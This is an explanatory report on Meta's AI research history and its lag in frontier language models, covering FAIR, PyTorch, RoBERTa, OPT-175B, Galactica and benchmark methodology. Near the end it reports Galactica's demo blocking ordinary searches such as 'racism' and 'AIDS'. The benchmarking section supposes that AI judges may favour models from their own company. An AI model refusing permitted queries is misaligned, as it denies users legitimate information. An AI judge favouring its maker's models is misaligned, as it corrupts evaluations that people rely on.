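# Whether Meta fell behind in frontier AI, and why

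## What would it mean for Meta to have fallen behind?

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In December 2013, the company, then called Facebook, opened an artificial intelligence laboratory called Facebook AI Research, or FAIR, led by the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was founded two years later, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021. FAIR published its work openly and produced PyTorch, a programming library that much of the field, including Meta's competitors, uses to build neural networks.

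Yet Meta's Llama 4 language models, released in April 2025, scored well below the best models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They also scored below a model that DeepSeek, a far smaller Chinese company, had released in January. A lack of money does not explain this. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while Meta's revenue that year was about $135 billion. Meta has since grown richer, with revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Meta, 2026), and its capital spending had nearly doubled in a year, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

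In the same earnings release, Meta quoted its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling a new model named Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available at its date. Taken literally, the phrase implies that no Llama model was ever a frontier model, though an earnings release is promotional and doesn't establish how well any model performs.

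### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. The model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

Making a language model starts with pretraining. The model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, predicting each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. This stage uses most of the text and usually costs the most money. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant, because it hasn't been trained to answer a question rather than follow it with more questions, which can be just as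 plausible a continuation.

Post-training refines a model for specific tasks after the main training, and improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Engineers show the model examples of good answers and then train it on judgements about which of two answers is better.

A newer kind of post-training uses reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. The model receives problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems or coding tasks with tests. It writes many attempts, and training makes the chains of steps that ended in correct answers more likely. The trained model works through long intermediate steps before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports particular gains from such systems in mathematics, coding and science.

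OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This matters for Meta because a laboratory that kept improving such models at the same pace as before would have fallen behind the leaders by about eight points a year.

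Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Many recent models save compute with a design called mixture of experts. It divides much of the network into parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula counts only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of its July 2025 version at 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which by the formula corresponds to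 about 36 trillion tokens. With all 235 billion parameters active, training on the same text would have taken more than ten times as much compute. However, the full set of parameters must still be held in memory, and a mixture of experts is harder to train stably than a network that uses all its parameters for every token.

More compute generally makes a better model, but how much better varies enormously between laboratories. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, at 4.2 × 10²⁴. The two models have nearly the same score. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the benefit of whatever the field learned between the two releases. Even so, a roughly hundredfold difference in compute leaves a lot of room for skill to matter, and is a reason for caution about inferring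 a strong model from a large compute budget.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if its maker does not publish the data and code. Meta released its Llama models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their leading models on their own servers and sold access. Openness does not directly affect how capable a model is, but it does affect who adopts it and what competitors can learn from it.

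### Four ways to be behind

People who say that Meta fell behind can mean at least four different things.

One measure is research influence, or how much other people's work builds on a laboratory's papers, methods and tools. A company can lead on this measure without having much to sell. For example, rivals' use of PyTorch to train their models shows Meta's influence but not how good Meta's own models are.

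A company can also fall behind in the capability of its best released model. This is what most people mean by the AI race, and it is the main sense used here. Outsiders cannot test the models that laboratories hold back, so a comparison of released models may overrate a company that releases quickly and underrate one that waits.

Product use is a separate measure, and heavy use is weak evidence that a model is good. Meta builds its assistant, Meta AI, into social networks that billions of people already open every day, so it can reach more people with a mediocre model than a young company can with an excellent one.

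The last is rate of progress, which is how fast a laboratory's models are improving, as opposed to how capable they are now. Suppose a laboratory is seven points below the best model on Epoch's index, and the best score is rising by 14 points a year. The laboratory is about six months behind. If its own score rises by 21 points a year, it will catch up in a year. If its score rises by only 10, it will fall further behind even though each of its models is better than the last.

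A lab's success in catching up also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has held the lead for much more than three months. The frontier barely moved during that year, so a lab needed less progress to narrow the gap then than it would to narrow it by the same amount in 2025 or 2026.

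### Two yardsticks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Once the good models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them. Two indices are meant to avoid this problem. Both combine many benchmarks, but they use different methods.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index comes from a company that tests models independently. Its current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one evaluation is a set of 66 tasks that a model must complete at a computer's command line, and another places the model inside simulated business projects that last several weeks and contain thousands of source files. The suite is mainly text and entirely in English. Artificial Analysis runs every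 model under the same conditions, which avoids the problem of companies reporting only flattering results.

For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats on certain models. This accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the choice of tests or graders. In the business projects, a panel of three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compares answers for quality and presentation. Using a panel is meant to dilute any favour a model might show to others from its own company, but Meta has no model on it. Nobody has shown that this lowers Meta's scores, but small differences between Meta and those three companies deserve some suspicion.

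A more serious limit is that scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped a broad knowledge test, a programming test and a mathematics competition that had counted in 2025. Version 5.0, in October, removed four more evaluations, added three and reset the weights. The best model in January scored 51, and in August, under version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Opus 5 in first place with 63. Some of that twelve-point rise came from better models and some from different tests, but the totals don't show how much came from each. Even the minor August update, which changed graders and refreshed one test, raised scores slightly without any change to the models, though the rankings stayed largely the same. For this reason, Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model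 designs, records the date with every score he copies from the index. The index is useful for ranking models on a given day, but not for measuring progress from Llama 4 to Muse.

For a line through time the Epoch Capabilities Index is the better instrument. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as:

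expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply it separates models near its own level. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the table of scores. Because the benchmarks overlap, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can share a scale even if they never took the same test.

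Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the index and reports scores for 264 models, each with at least four results. It leaves out everything from before 2023 because the results are too sparse, so the index has no score for any language model Meta built before the first LLaMA.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Each score comes with a 90% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. For Muse Spark, Meta's model of April 2026, this range was about six points, or five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The central estimates also change, because each new result affects the whole fit. Two of Epoch's tables from 2026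 list Muse Spark at 152.6 and 154.6. Epoch changed its method on 4 November 2026, partly to make its uncertainty estimates more reliable, and figures from before and after that date should not be used in the same calculation. The scores can support a claim that Meta trailed by many months, but a claim that it trailed by two or three is shaky.

Both indices are vulnerable to benchmark tuning, in which developers fit a model, or the version they submit for testing, to a benchmark so that its score overstates its general ability. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says there is some evidence that open-weight models may be tuned more aggressively. If so, the scores understate the gap between Meta's open Llama models and its rivals' closed models.

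### Three explanations

Three explanations for a gap, if the measurements do show one, recur in the arguments about Meta. We would expect to find different evidence in the record under each.

The late-entry explanation is that Meta trailed because it began serious work on large language models after its rivals. FAIR's age would not matter, because a laboratory can spend years on other branches of AI. If this is right, the gap should narrow as Meta gathers the data, computing clusters and practical experience that the others already had. Evidence against it would be a gap that narrows and then reopens, or a laboratory that started even later and got ahead. xAI and DeepSeek, which both date from 2023, are therefore hard to reconcile with this explanation.

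According to the strategic-drift explanation, Meta's leaders pursued other aims, or kept changing them, and the models suffered from divided attention. If so, the models should be good at whatever the leaders were asking for in a given year, weak at what they neglected, and worst just after a change of direction. But almost any disappointing model can be blamed on the wrong goal afterwards, so the explanation needs evidence of the leaders' aims that predates the results, such as budgets, staffing and public commitments.

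The execution explanation is that Meta had enough time, people and money, but trailed because of how it organised and carried out the work. If so, Meta should have failed even when it had every resource it could have bought, and should recover when the organisation changes. Meta reorganised in June 2025, but it also hired new people and raised its spending in the same period, so a recovery after that date would be consistent with this explanation without proving it. Better evidence would come from inside the failed projects, such as decisions that people working on them thought were mistaken at the time, or problems that other laboratories with similar resources had avoided.

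More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones can apply to different years. For example, a late start might explain Meta's position in 2023, and bad execution its position in 2025.

### Timeline

- **December 2013:** Facebook opens FAIR.
- **February 2023:** Meta releases LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in four sizes.
- **July 2024:** Meta releases Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters.
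- **April 2025:** Meta releases Llama 4 in two versions, Scout and Maverick.
- **June 2025:** Meta moves all its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- **April to October 2026:** The new division releases Muse Spark and its successors, and Zuckerberg calls Muse Wonder Meta's first frontier model.

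## How strong was Meta's AI research before ChatGPT?

Meta was one of the most influential AI research companies in the world when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Competitors trained their models with its software, and its researchers had set records in computer vision, speech recognition and translation. They had done much less with very large models that write text, such as ChatGPT.

### How FAIR began

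In 2013, the year it founded FAIR, Facebook also held talks to buy DeepMind, a London AI start-up led by Demis Hassabis. The talks fell through, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million. Zuckerberg said years later that he had wanted the company. Business Insider took his remarks to suggest that Hassabis had used Facebook's interest to get a better deal from Google.

LeCun was a professor at New York University (NYU), known for developing convolutional networks, a kind of neural network that is good at recognising objects in images. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science soon after he took the job at Facebook, he said that the company first called him and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, for advice on entering the field. When Facebook asked whether he would join, he said that he would not leave NYU or New York, and suggested other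 people. He told Zuckerberg the same by telephone. He changed his mind after they met in California, because Zuckerberg wanted an advanced laboratory with very ambitious goals and Facebook would let him stay in New York and keep working part-time at NYU. He kept his students and his teaching, and gave up only the directorship of the university's data science centre. He was still a professor at NYU in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that he planned to leave Meta.

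Facebook announced the appointment on 9 December 2013, presenting it as a partnership with NYU. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (Lever, 2013) reported that the company hoped to use its enormous store of data. The laboratory started with teams in New York, London and at Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Five years later, Facebook listed eight sites, including Paris, Montreal and Tel Aviv.

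Facebook (2019) later wrote that one of FAIR's founding goals was to work toward systems with human-level intelligence. LeCun told his NYU interviewer that this was far away, and that in the meantime AI would help Facebook work out what each user wanted to see. FAIR and OpenAI had similar long-term ambitions but disagreed about how to achieve them, so FAIR's later lag behind OpenAI was not due to a more modest aim.

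Most of what is known about the terms comes from people who worked at FAIR. In Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, LeCun recalled Zuckerberg offering him "carte blanche" to build the best AI laboratory in the world, and he used the same phrase to The Next Web (2020) about his freedom to organise it. His model was Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory where he had worked in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he described the method as hiring the best people, giving them what they need, pointing them in a good direction and getting out of their way. He argued that researchers whose managers steer them closely produce only the results that everyone expected.

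FAIR published its papers early and usually released the code. LeCun says this openness helps because good scientists are hard to hire if they can't discuss their work, and people who expect outside criticism use better methods. He says it also helps managers, who can rarely tell whether a piece of research will matter in ten years but can see whether other laboratories are using it. He accepts that a company may need to keep quiet about work that is close to a product.

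Meta's leadership supported the policy. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Soumith Chintala (2025), who led PyTorch for almost eight years, credits Zuckerberg and Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, with believing that open source was good business as well as good in principle. He says that neither FAIR nor PyTorch would have happened without them. This is a farewell post, and Chintala admits to romanticising the early years, but his account is consistent with FAIR's practice of giving away work that competitors could use. The post also shows how open the laboratory was to outside collaboration. Chintala recalls working on image-generating networks with Alec Radford, who went on to write OpenAI's first GPT papers.

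### PyTorch

PyTorch, first released in January 2017, is probably FAIR's most influential product. To train a neural network, software has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and libraries like PyTorch do this automatically. With most earlier libraries, including Google's TensorFlow, the programmer first described the whole calculation as a fixed graph, and the library then ran it on batches of data. This helps the library run the calculation efficiently, but makes it hard for the programmer to stop partway and inspect the intermediate results.

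PyTorch instead runs each line of an ordinary Python program immediately. It records the operations as they happen, then works backwards through the record to find how each parameter should change. A researcher can print an intermediate result, use a normal debugger, or write a network that behaves differently on each input.

Other libraries, such as Chainer, already worked this way, but people expected it to be slow. In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) tested six models and found that PyTorch was within 17% of the fastest library on every one. On a translation model, PyTorch processed about 15,500 tokens per second and TensorFlow about 9,600. Speeds were mostly similar because the libraries used the same Nvidia code for the heavy arithmetic. If speeds are nearly the same, researchers will tend to pick whichever library is easiest to use.

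Researchers adopted PyTorch quickly. Paszke and colleagues counted 296 submissions to a single 2019 conference that mentioned it. OpenAI made it its main library in January 2020, four months before publishing GPT-3, the model that made very large language models famous. OpenAI switched mainly to make its researchers more productive, and OpenAI (2020) reported that the change had cut the time to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. Facebook had given PyTorch away, and in doing so sped up research at the company that would later overtake it.

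PyTorch was always a collaboration with people outside Facebook, though. Ten of the 2019 paper's 21 authors gave affiliations outside the company, including Oxford, Nvidia and Google, and the first author was at the University of Warsaw. Estimates of PyTorch's current share differ. Meta (2025) put it at 70% of AI research implementations and 63% of training models, while Chintala claims adoption above 90%. Both have an interest in PyTorch's success, and they are probably counting different things, but any of these figures would make it the dominant library.

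### Vision, speech, translation and proteins

Computer vision was FAIR's strongest subject from the start. *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Schroepfer, 2015) announced a system that separated the objects in a photograph 30% faster than earlier systems and needed a tenth of the training data. Its best-known successor is Mask R-CNN, from 2017. Earlier detectors drew a box around each object and named it. Mask R-CNN adds a small network that marks which pixels inside the box belong to the object, and it avoids a rounding step that had made the outlines less accurate. The paper won the best paper prize at that year's International Conference on Computer Vision. MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests for AI hardware, later included training a Mask R-CNN model, so chip makers competed on how fast their hardware could train a model designed at Facebook.

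FAIR released fastText, a tool for processing language, in 2016. It represents a word using the short sequences of letters inside it, so it can handle rare words and misspellings, and it trains in minutes on an ordinary processor. It is simple by today's standards but still useful for sorting web pages. DeepSeek, for example, used it to find mathematical pages for a 2024 model's training data.

A toolkit called fairseq let researchers train models that turn one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one. Facebook's translation team used it in an annual international competition in 2019, where human judges ranked the team's systems first in all four language directions it entered. In 2022 Meta released a single model that translates between 200 languages, many of which commercial services did not support, and Wikipedia's editors could use it to translate articles.

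BART, a 2019 model, learned to reconstruct passages after parts of them had been deleted, masked or shuffled. This made it good at summarising, where the output is new text closely based on the input.

FAIR's researchers took a similar approach to speech with wav2vec 2.0 in 2020. The model first trains on untranscribed recordings with parts of the signal hidden, learning to pick the correct hidden piece out of several candidates. It then needs very few transcribed recordings. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech and ten minutes of transcribed speech, it got about 5% of words wrong on clear recordings from a standard test. The approach matters most for languages with almost no transcribed audio.

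The same method of hiding part of the data and predicting it also works for proteins, which are chains of amino acids that can be written as strings of letters. Models in FAIR's ESM series learned from hundreds of millions of these strings, and in 2022 the team used one to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins. FAIR was second to DeepMind in this area, since DeepMind's AlphaFold was generally more accurate, though slower.

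Meta described Cicero in *Science* on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cicero plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in conversation and often betray them. It combines a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained like BART, with a planning program that predicts what the other players will do and chooses the moves its messages should support. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than once. It could hold a purposeful conversation, but only about Diplomacy.

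### RoBERTa and undertrained models

RoBERTa, a language model from July 2019, is the result most relevant to Meta's later trouble. It began as an attempt to reproduce BERT, which Google had released the year before.

During BERT's pretraining, a program selects 15% of the tokens in a passage and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. It also predicts whether one piece of text came right after another in the same document. Engineers then fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a review is positive. A model trained this way is good at classifying text and finding answers in it, but is not suited to writing paragraphs as a chatbot does.

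After BERT, several groups published models with new training methods and higher scores. They had also used more text and computation, so nobody could tell what had caused the improvement. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and varied the training.

The researchers began with a small version of BERT and changed one thing at a time. Choosing new words to hide on each pass, instead of reusing a few fixed patterns, made little difference. Dropping the task of judging whether two pieces of text were consecutive helped slightly, although BERT's creators had thought the task important. Larger batches, with total computation held constant, made the model somewhat better at predicting hidden words.

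They then combined these changes in a model with the same architecture as the large version of BERT, with 355 million parameters, and increased the training in stages. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on three tests. In SQuAD 2.0, a model must answer a question from a paragraph or say that the paragraph does not contain the answer. In MNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. The second column shows how many sequences of text each model processed compared with BERT, calculated from the batch sizes and numbers of steps.

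| Model | Sequences processed (BERT = 1) | Text | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large version | 1 | 16 GB | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 3.2 | 16 GB | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| With more text | 3.2 | 160 GB | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| 300,000 steps | 9.6 | 160 GB | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| 500,000 steps | 16 | 160 GB | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

On SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa scored 7.6 points higher than BERT, and 5.5 of those points came before the researchers added more training text. Those 5.5 points can't all be credited to a better training method, because even the first RoBERTa model processed more than three times as many sequences as BERT. It also used full-length sequences throughout, while BERT used shorter ones for most of its training. Using ten times as much text for the same number of steps added only 0.4 points, and training five times as long on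 the larger collection added another 1.7.

The gains were larger on other tests. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 83.2%. On RTE, a small test of whether one statement implies another, it rose from 70.4% to 86.6%. RTE is one of nine tasks in the GLUE collection, whose public leaderboard was then the main contest between language models. RoBERTa took first place with an average of 88.5, just ahead of XLNet, a model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google with a different training method, which scored 88.4.

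Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", and that with enough training its method could match everything published since. They acknowledged that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning. Even their longest-trained model showed no sign of overfitting, or memorising its training text and doing worse on new text, and they expected further training to help.

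According to *MosaicBERT* (2023), many of RoBERTa's training choices became standard practice. FAIR had good evidence in 2019 that existing language models had been trained on too little text. In March 2022, DeepMind's researchers made a similar argument about much larger, text-generating models, which changed how the field divided its computing budgets between model size and training data.

The RoBERTa experiments showed that more training helped a model of fixed size. However, training compute also depends on model size. Liu and colleagues left larger architectures to future work, so they had no evidence about what a model hundreds of times bigger might do. Google scaled up model size first, and its T5 model, with up to 11 billion parameters, passed RoBERTa on GLUE within three months.

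OpenAI then went much further with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as RoBERTa. By the usual approximation, RoBERTa's full run took about 4.4 × 10²¹ operations:

6 × 355 million parameters × 2 trillion tokens ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹

Most of those tokens were repeats, because the model went through the same 160 GB of text many times. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 70 times as many as RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps in about a day on 1,024 Nvidia processors, so the full 500,000 steps would have taken about five days. At the same pace, those processors would have needed almost a year to train GPT-3. Better software would have shortened this considerably, but the company's management would still have had to decide on a run of that size, whereas a group of researchers could plausibly get the machines for RoBERTa.

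### Compared with Google, DeepMind and OpenAI

Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) describes a decade of breakthroughs, but company retrospectives don't help in ranking laboratories, because any of FAIR's competitors could publish something similar.

The use of research software is a better measure. Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow's Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning* reports that at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 166 papers used Facebook's PyTorch in 2019 and 74 used Google's TensorFlow. A year earlier TensorFlow had been ahead. Researchers at universities and other companies were free to choose either tool. But the popularity of one very successful tool is weak evidence of the quality of FAIR's other research, and Futurum Group still considered TensorFlow stronger for running finished products.

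Counting papers gives a different ranking, because Google and DeepMind together published far more than Facebook at the main machine-learning conferences of the late 2010s. But such counts favour large organisations and treat minor and major papers as equal. Citations correct for the second problem to some extent, but they favour papers with widely used code and so overstate FAIR's strength. Paper counts also understate the strength of OpenAI, which published relatively little but had the best text generator in the world by 2020.

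FAIR's strength varied by field. It had a lasting lead in tools. In vision it was among the two or three best groups in the world for most of the period, though from 2020 some of the most important new ideas came from Google and OpenAI. Its work on translation was outstanding, especially for neglected languages. In speech it led on learning from small amounts of transcribed audio, but its lead was no longer clear by the time of ChatGPT, because in September 2022 OpenAI had released Whisper, a strong recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio.

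FAIR's work on language models mostly improved on designs from elsewhere. Google's researchers invented BERT and the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. FAIR did valuable work showing how much better a model like BERT could get with proper training, but it was late to build very large text generators. BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook released in April 2020, had up to 9.4 billion parameters, and GPT-3 followed a month later with almost 19 times as many. Meta did not release a model of GPT-3's size, OPT-175B, until May 2022. Galactica, its model for scientific writing, stayed online for three days that November.

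LeCun's interests may have made FAIR slower to bet heavily on language. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that he "wasn't particularly interested" in language processing, though he thought it useful, and that predicting the next word worked surprisingly well. He had spent years trying to get machines to learn by predicting video, because he believed that a system that could do this would understand how the physical world behaves. Video turned out to be much harder than text. But LeCun gave up the day-to-day running of FAIR in 2018, before RoBERTa and GPT-3, and he had given researchers there the freedom to work on language, which some did. His preferences can explain why he didn't champion a very large model himself, but not why nobody else at Facebook got the computing power to build one.

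## Why did Meta not have a leading language model by the end of 2022?

In 2022 Meta released two language models with more than 100 billion parameters, OPT-175B in May and Galactica in November. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3, which OpenAI had published two years earlier. Galactica did well on scientific questions, but Meta withdrew its public demo within three days. By then Google and DeepMind had described better general models, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Meta could evidently train very large models, so something other than inability must explain why it did not produce a leading one.

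### OPT-175B

In 2021, almost no language models of GPT-3's size had parameters that outsiders could study. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's effort to build models of about the same size and quality as GPT-3 and share them with researchers, who could then investigate problems such as bias and toxic output. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, and gave researchers the largest version on request, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Because the project aimed to match GPT-3, even complete success would have left Meta with the equivalent of a 2020 model.

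The paper has 19 authors, ten of whom trained and monitored the largest model. They used 992 Nvidia A100 processors, rented from Microsoft's cloud service, from early November 2021 to early January 2022.

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts of the training run and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. A model of this size is spread across all the machines, so one faulty machine can stop the whole job. The engineers then have to find the fault, remove the machine and resume from the last saved copy of the model. The team took more than 100 machines out of service during the run.

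Training also became unstable at times, with the model's error rising sharply instead of falling. The engineers could usually recover by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters. They also tried a simpler training algorithm partway through, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Training took two months, though it would have taken about 34 days at the best speed the team reached.

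Meta published the engineers' logbook, which is more than 100 pages long. Laboratories rarely release such records, and this one shows how much of the work of training a large model is keeping the machines running.

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, its average was close to GPT-3's. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, which were very small or erratic, neither model's scores followed a clear pattern. The researchers describe OPT-175B's average with worked examples as similar to GPT-3's in one place and as lagging behind it in another. OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech but also produced toxic text more often, probably because its training data included a lot of unmoderated Reddit discussion.

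OPT-175B's most serious weakness as a product was that it didn't follow instructions well. It tended to respond to a command by writing a dialogue that began with the command, instead of carrying it out. In March 2022 OpenAI had described a remedy, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI later used a similar method for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues suggested this kind of training as future work and called the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

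Meta adapted OPT-175B for conversation and put the resulting chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online for users in the United States in August 2022. This gave Meta a public chatbot with 175 billion parameters almost four months before ChatGPT, but BlenderBot 3 was a research demonstration and never became a major product.

### Too little text for its size

A laboratory with a fixed computing budget has to choose between training a larger model and training on more text. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of any extra computing power should go toward larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the researchers were wrong because they extrapolated from the early part of training instead of from completed runs.

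Rae, Vinyals, Sifre and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested the question again in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a model with twice as many parameters should also get twice as many training tokens. They then built Chinchilla, which used as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

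The ratio for OPT-175B depends on how many tokens the model processed. Its training text contained about 180 billion tokens, but the team planned the learning rate over 300 billion, as many as GPT-3 had processed. The total computation confirms the larger figure. The run took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, or roughly eight per parameter for each of 300 billion tokens. Training normally takes six, and the other two came from recalculating intermediate results that the software had discarded to save memory. OPT-175B must therefore have gone through its training text about 1.7 times.

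| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of OPT-175B's size would need 3.5 trillion tokens, almost twelve times as many as it processed. That would also have cost twelve times as much, so it is more useful to ask what Meta could have built with the same computing. By the usual approximation, OPT-175B's training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. If N is the number of parameters and the number of tokens is 20N, then:

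6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10²³

N ≈ 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens

A model less than a third of the size would probably have performed better, and would have been much cheaper to run. But Meta would have needed more than five times as much text, or would have had to train several times on the text it already had.

Meta was not the only laboratory to make this mistake. DeepMind's paper came out in late March 2022, more than eleven weeks after OPT-175B's training ended, and DeepMind had given Gopher even less text for its size. The OPT team was deliberately following GPT-3's design. One of its members, Myle Ott, had worked on RoBERTa, but that project had shown the value of longer training only for a model of fixed size. The two laboratories differed in that DeepMind used hundreds of training runs to check the accepted recipe while Meta was reproducing it.

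### Galactica

Meta designed Galactica to help scientists cope with the number of papers being published. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that a language model could do more than a search engine by combining what it had read into summaries, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, and perhaps by finding connections between separate pieces of research.

They trained it on several passes through a carefully selected collection of 106 billion tokens, far less text than most models of its size received. About 83% came from 48 million papers, and the rest included code, reference works, chemical formulas and protein sequences. They also added special markers around citations, so that a user could ask for a suitable reference, and around step-by-step working, so that the model would learn to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation.

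The largest version of Galactica had 120 billion parameters. It scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. On the mathematical parts of a broad knowledge test, Galactica scored 41.3% and Chinchilla 35.7%. On recalling equations, it scored 68.2% and the latest GPT-3 scored 49.0%. Galactica even did better than OPT-175B on BIG-bench, a large collection of general tasks.

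Some of these comparisons make Galactica look better than it was, because Taylor and colleagues included examples of particular kinds of task in its pretraining data, such as worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The models it beat may not have been trained on similar examples. Even so, the results are impressive for nine authors and a small amount of training text, and they suggest that Meta had people who could find ways to improve on GPT-3.

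The public demonstration of Galactica went badly. The model wrote fluent scientific prose that was often false, and it cited papers that did not exist. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) lists output on the benefits of eating crushed glass among the examples that appalled scientists. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science*, the computer vision researcher Michael Black called Galactica a danger to science, and the linguist Emily Bender objected that language models have access only to patterns in the words they are trained on, not to truth. Others complained that the demonstration blocked too much. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, told Vice that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

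Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November but left the model available to researchers. LeCun blamed the critics, writing that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later, Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project but people had expected a product, and that Meta had misjudged those expectations and released it without a guide to responsible use. She also said that Galactica made things up less often than other models because it was trained on scientific text.

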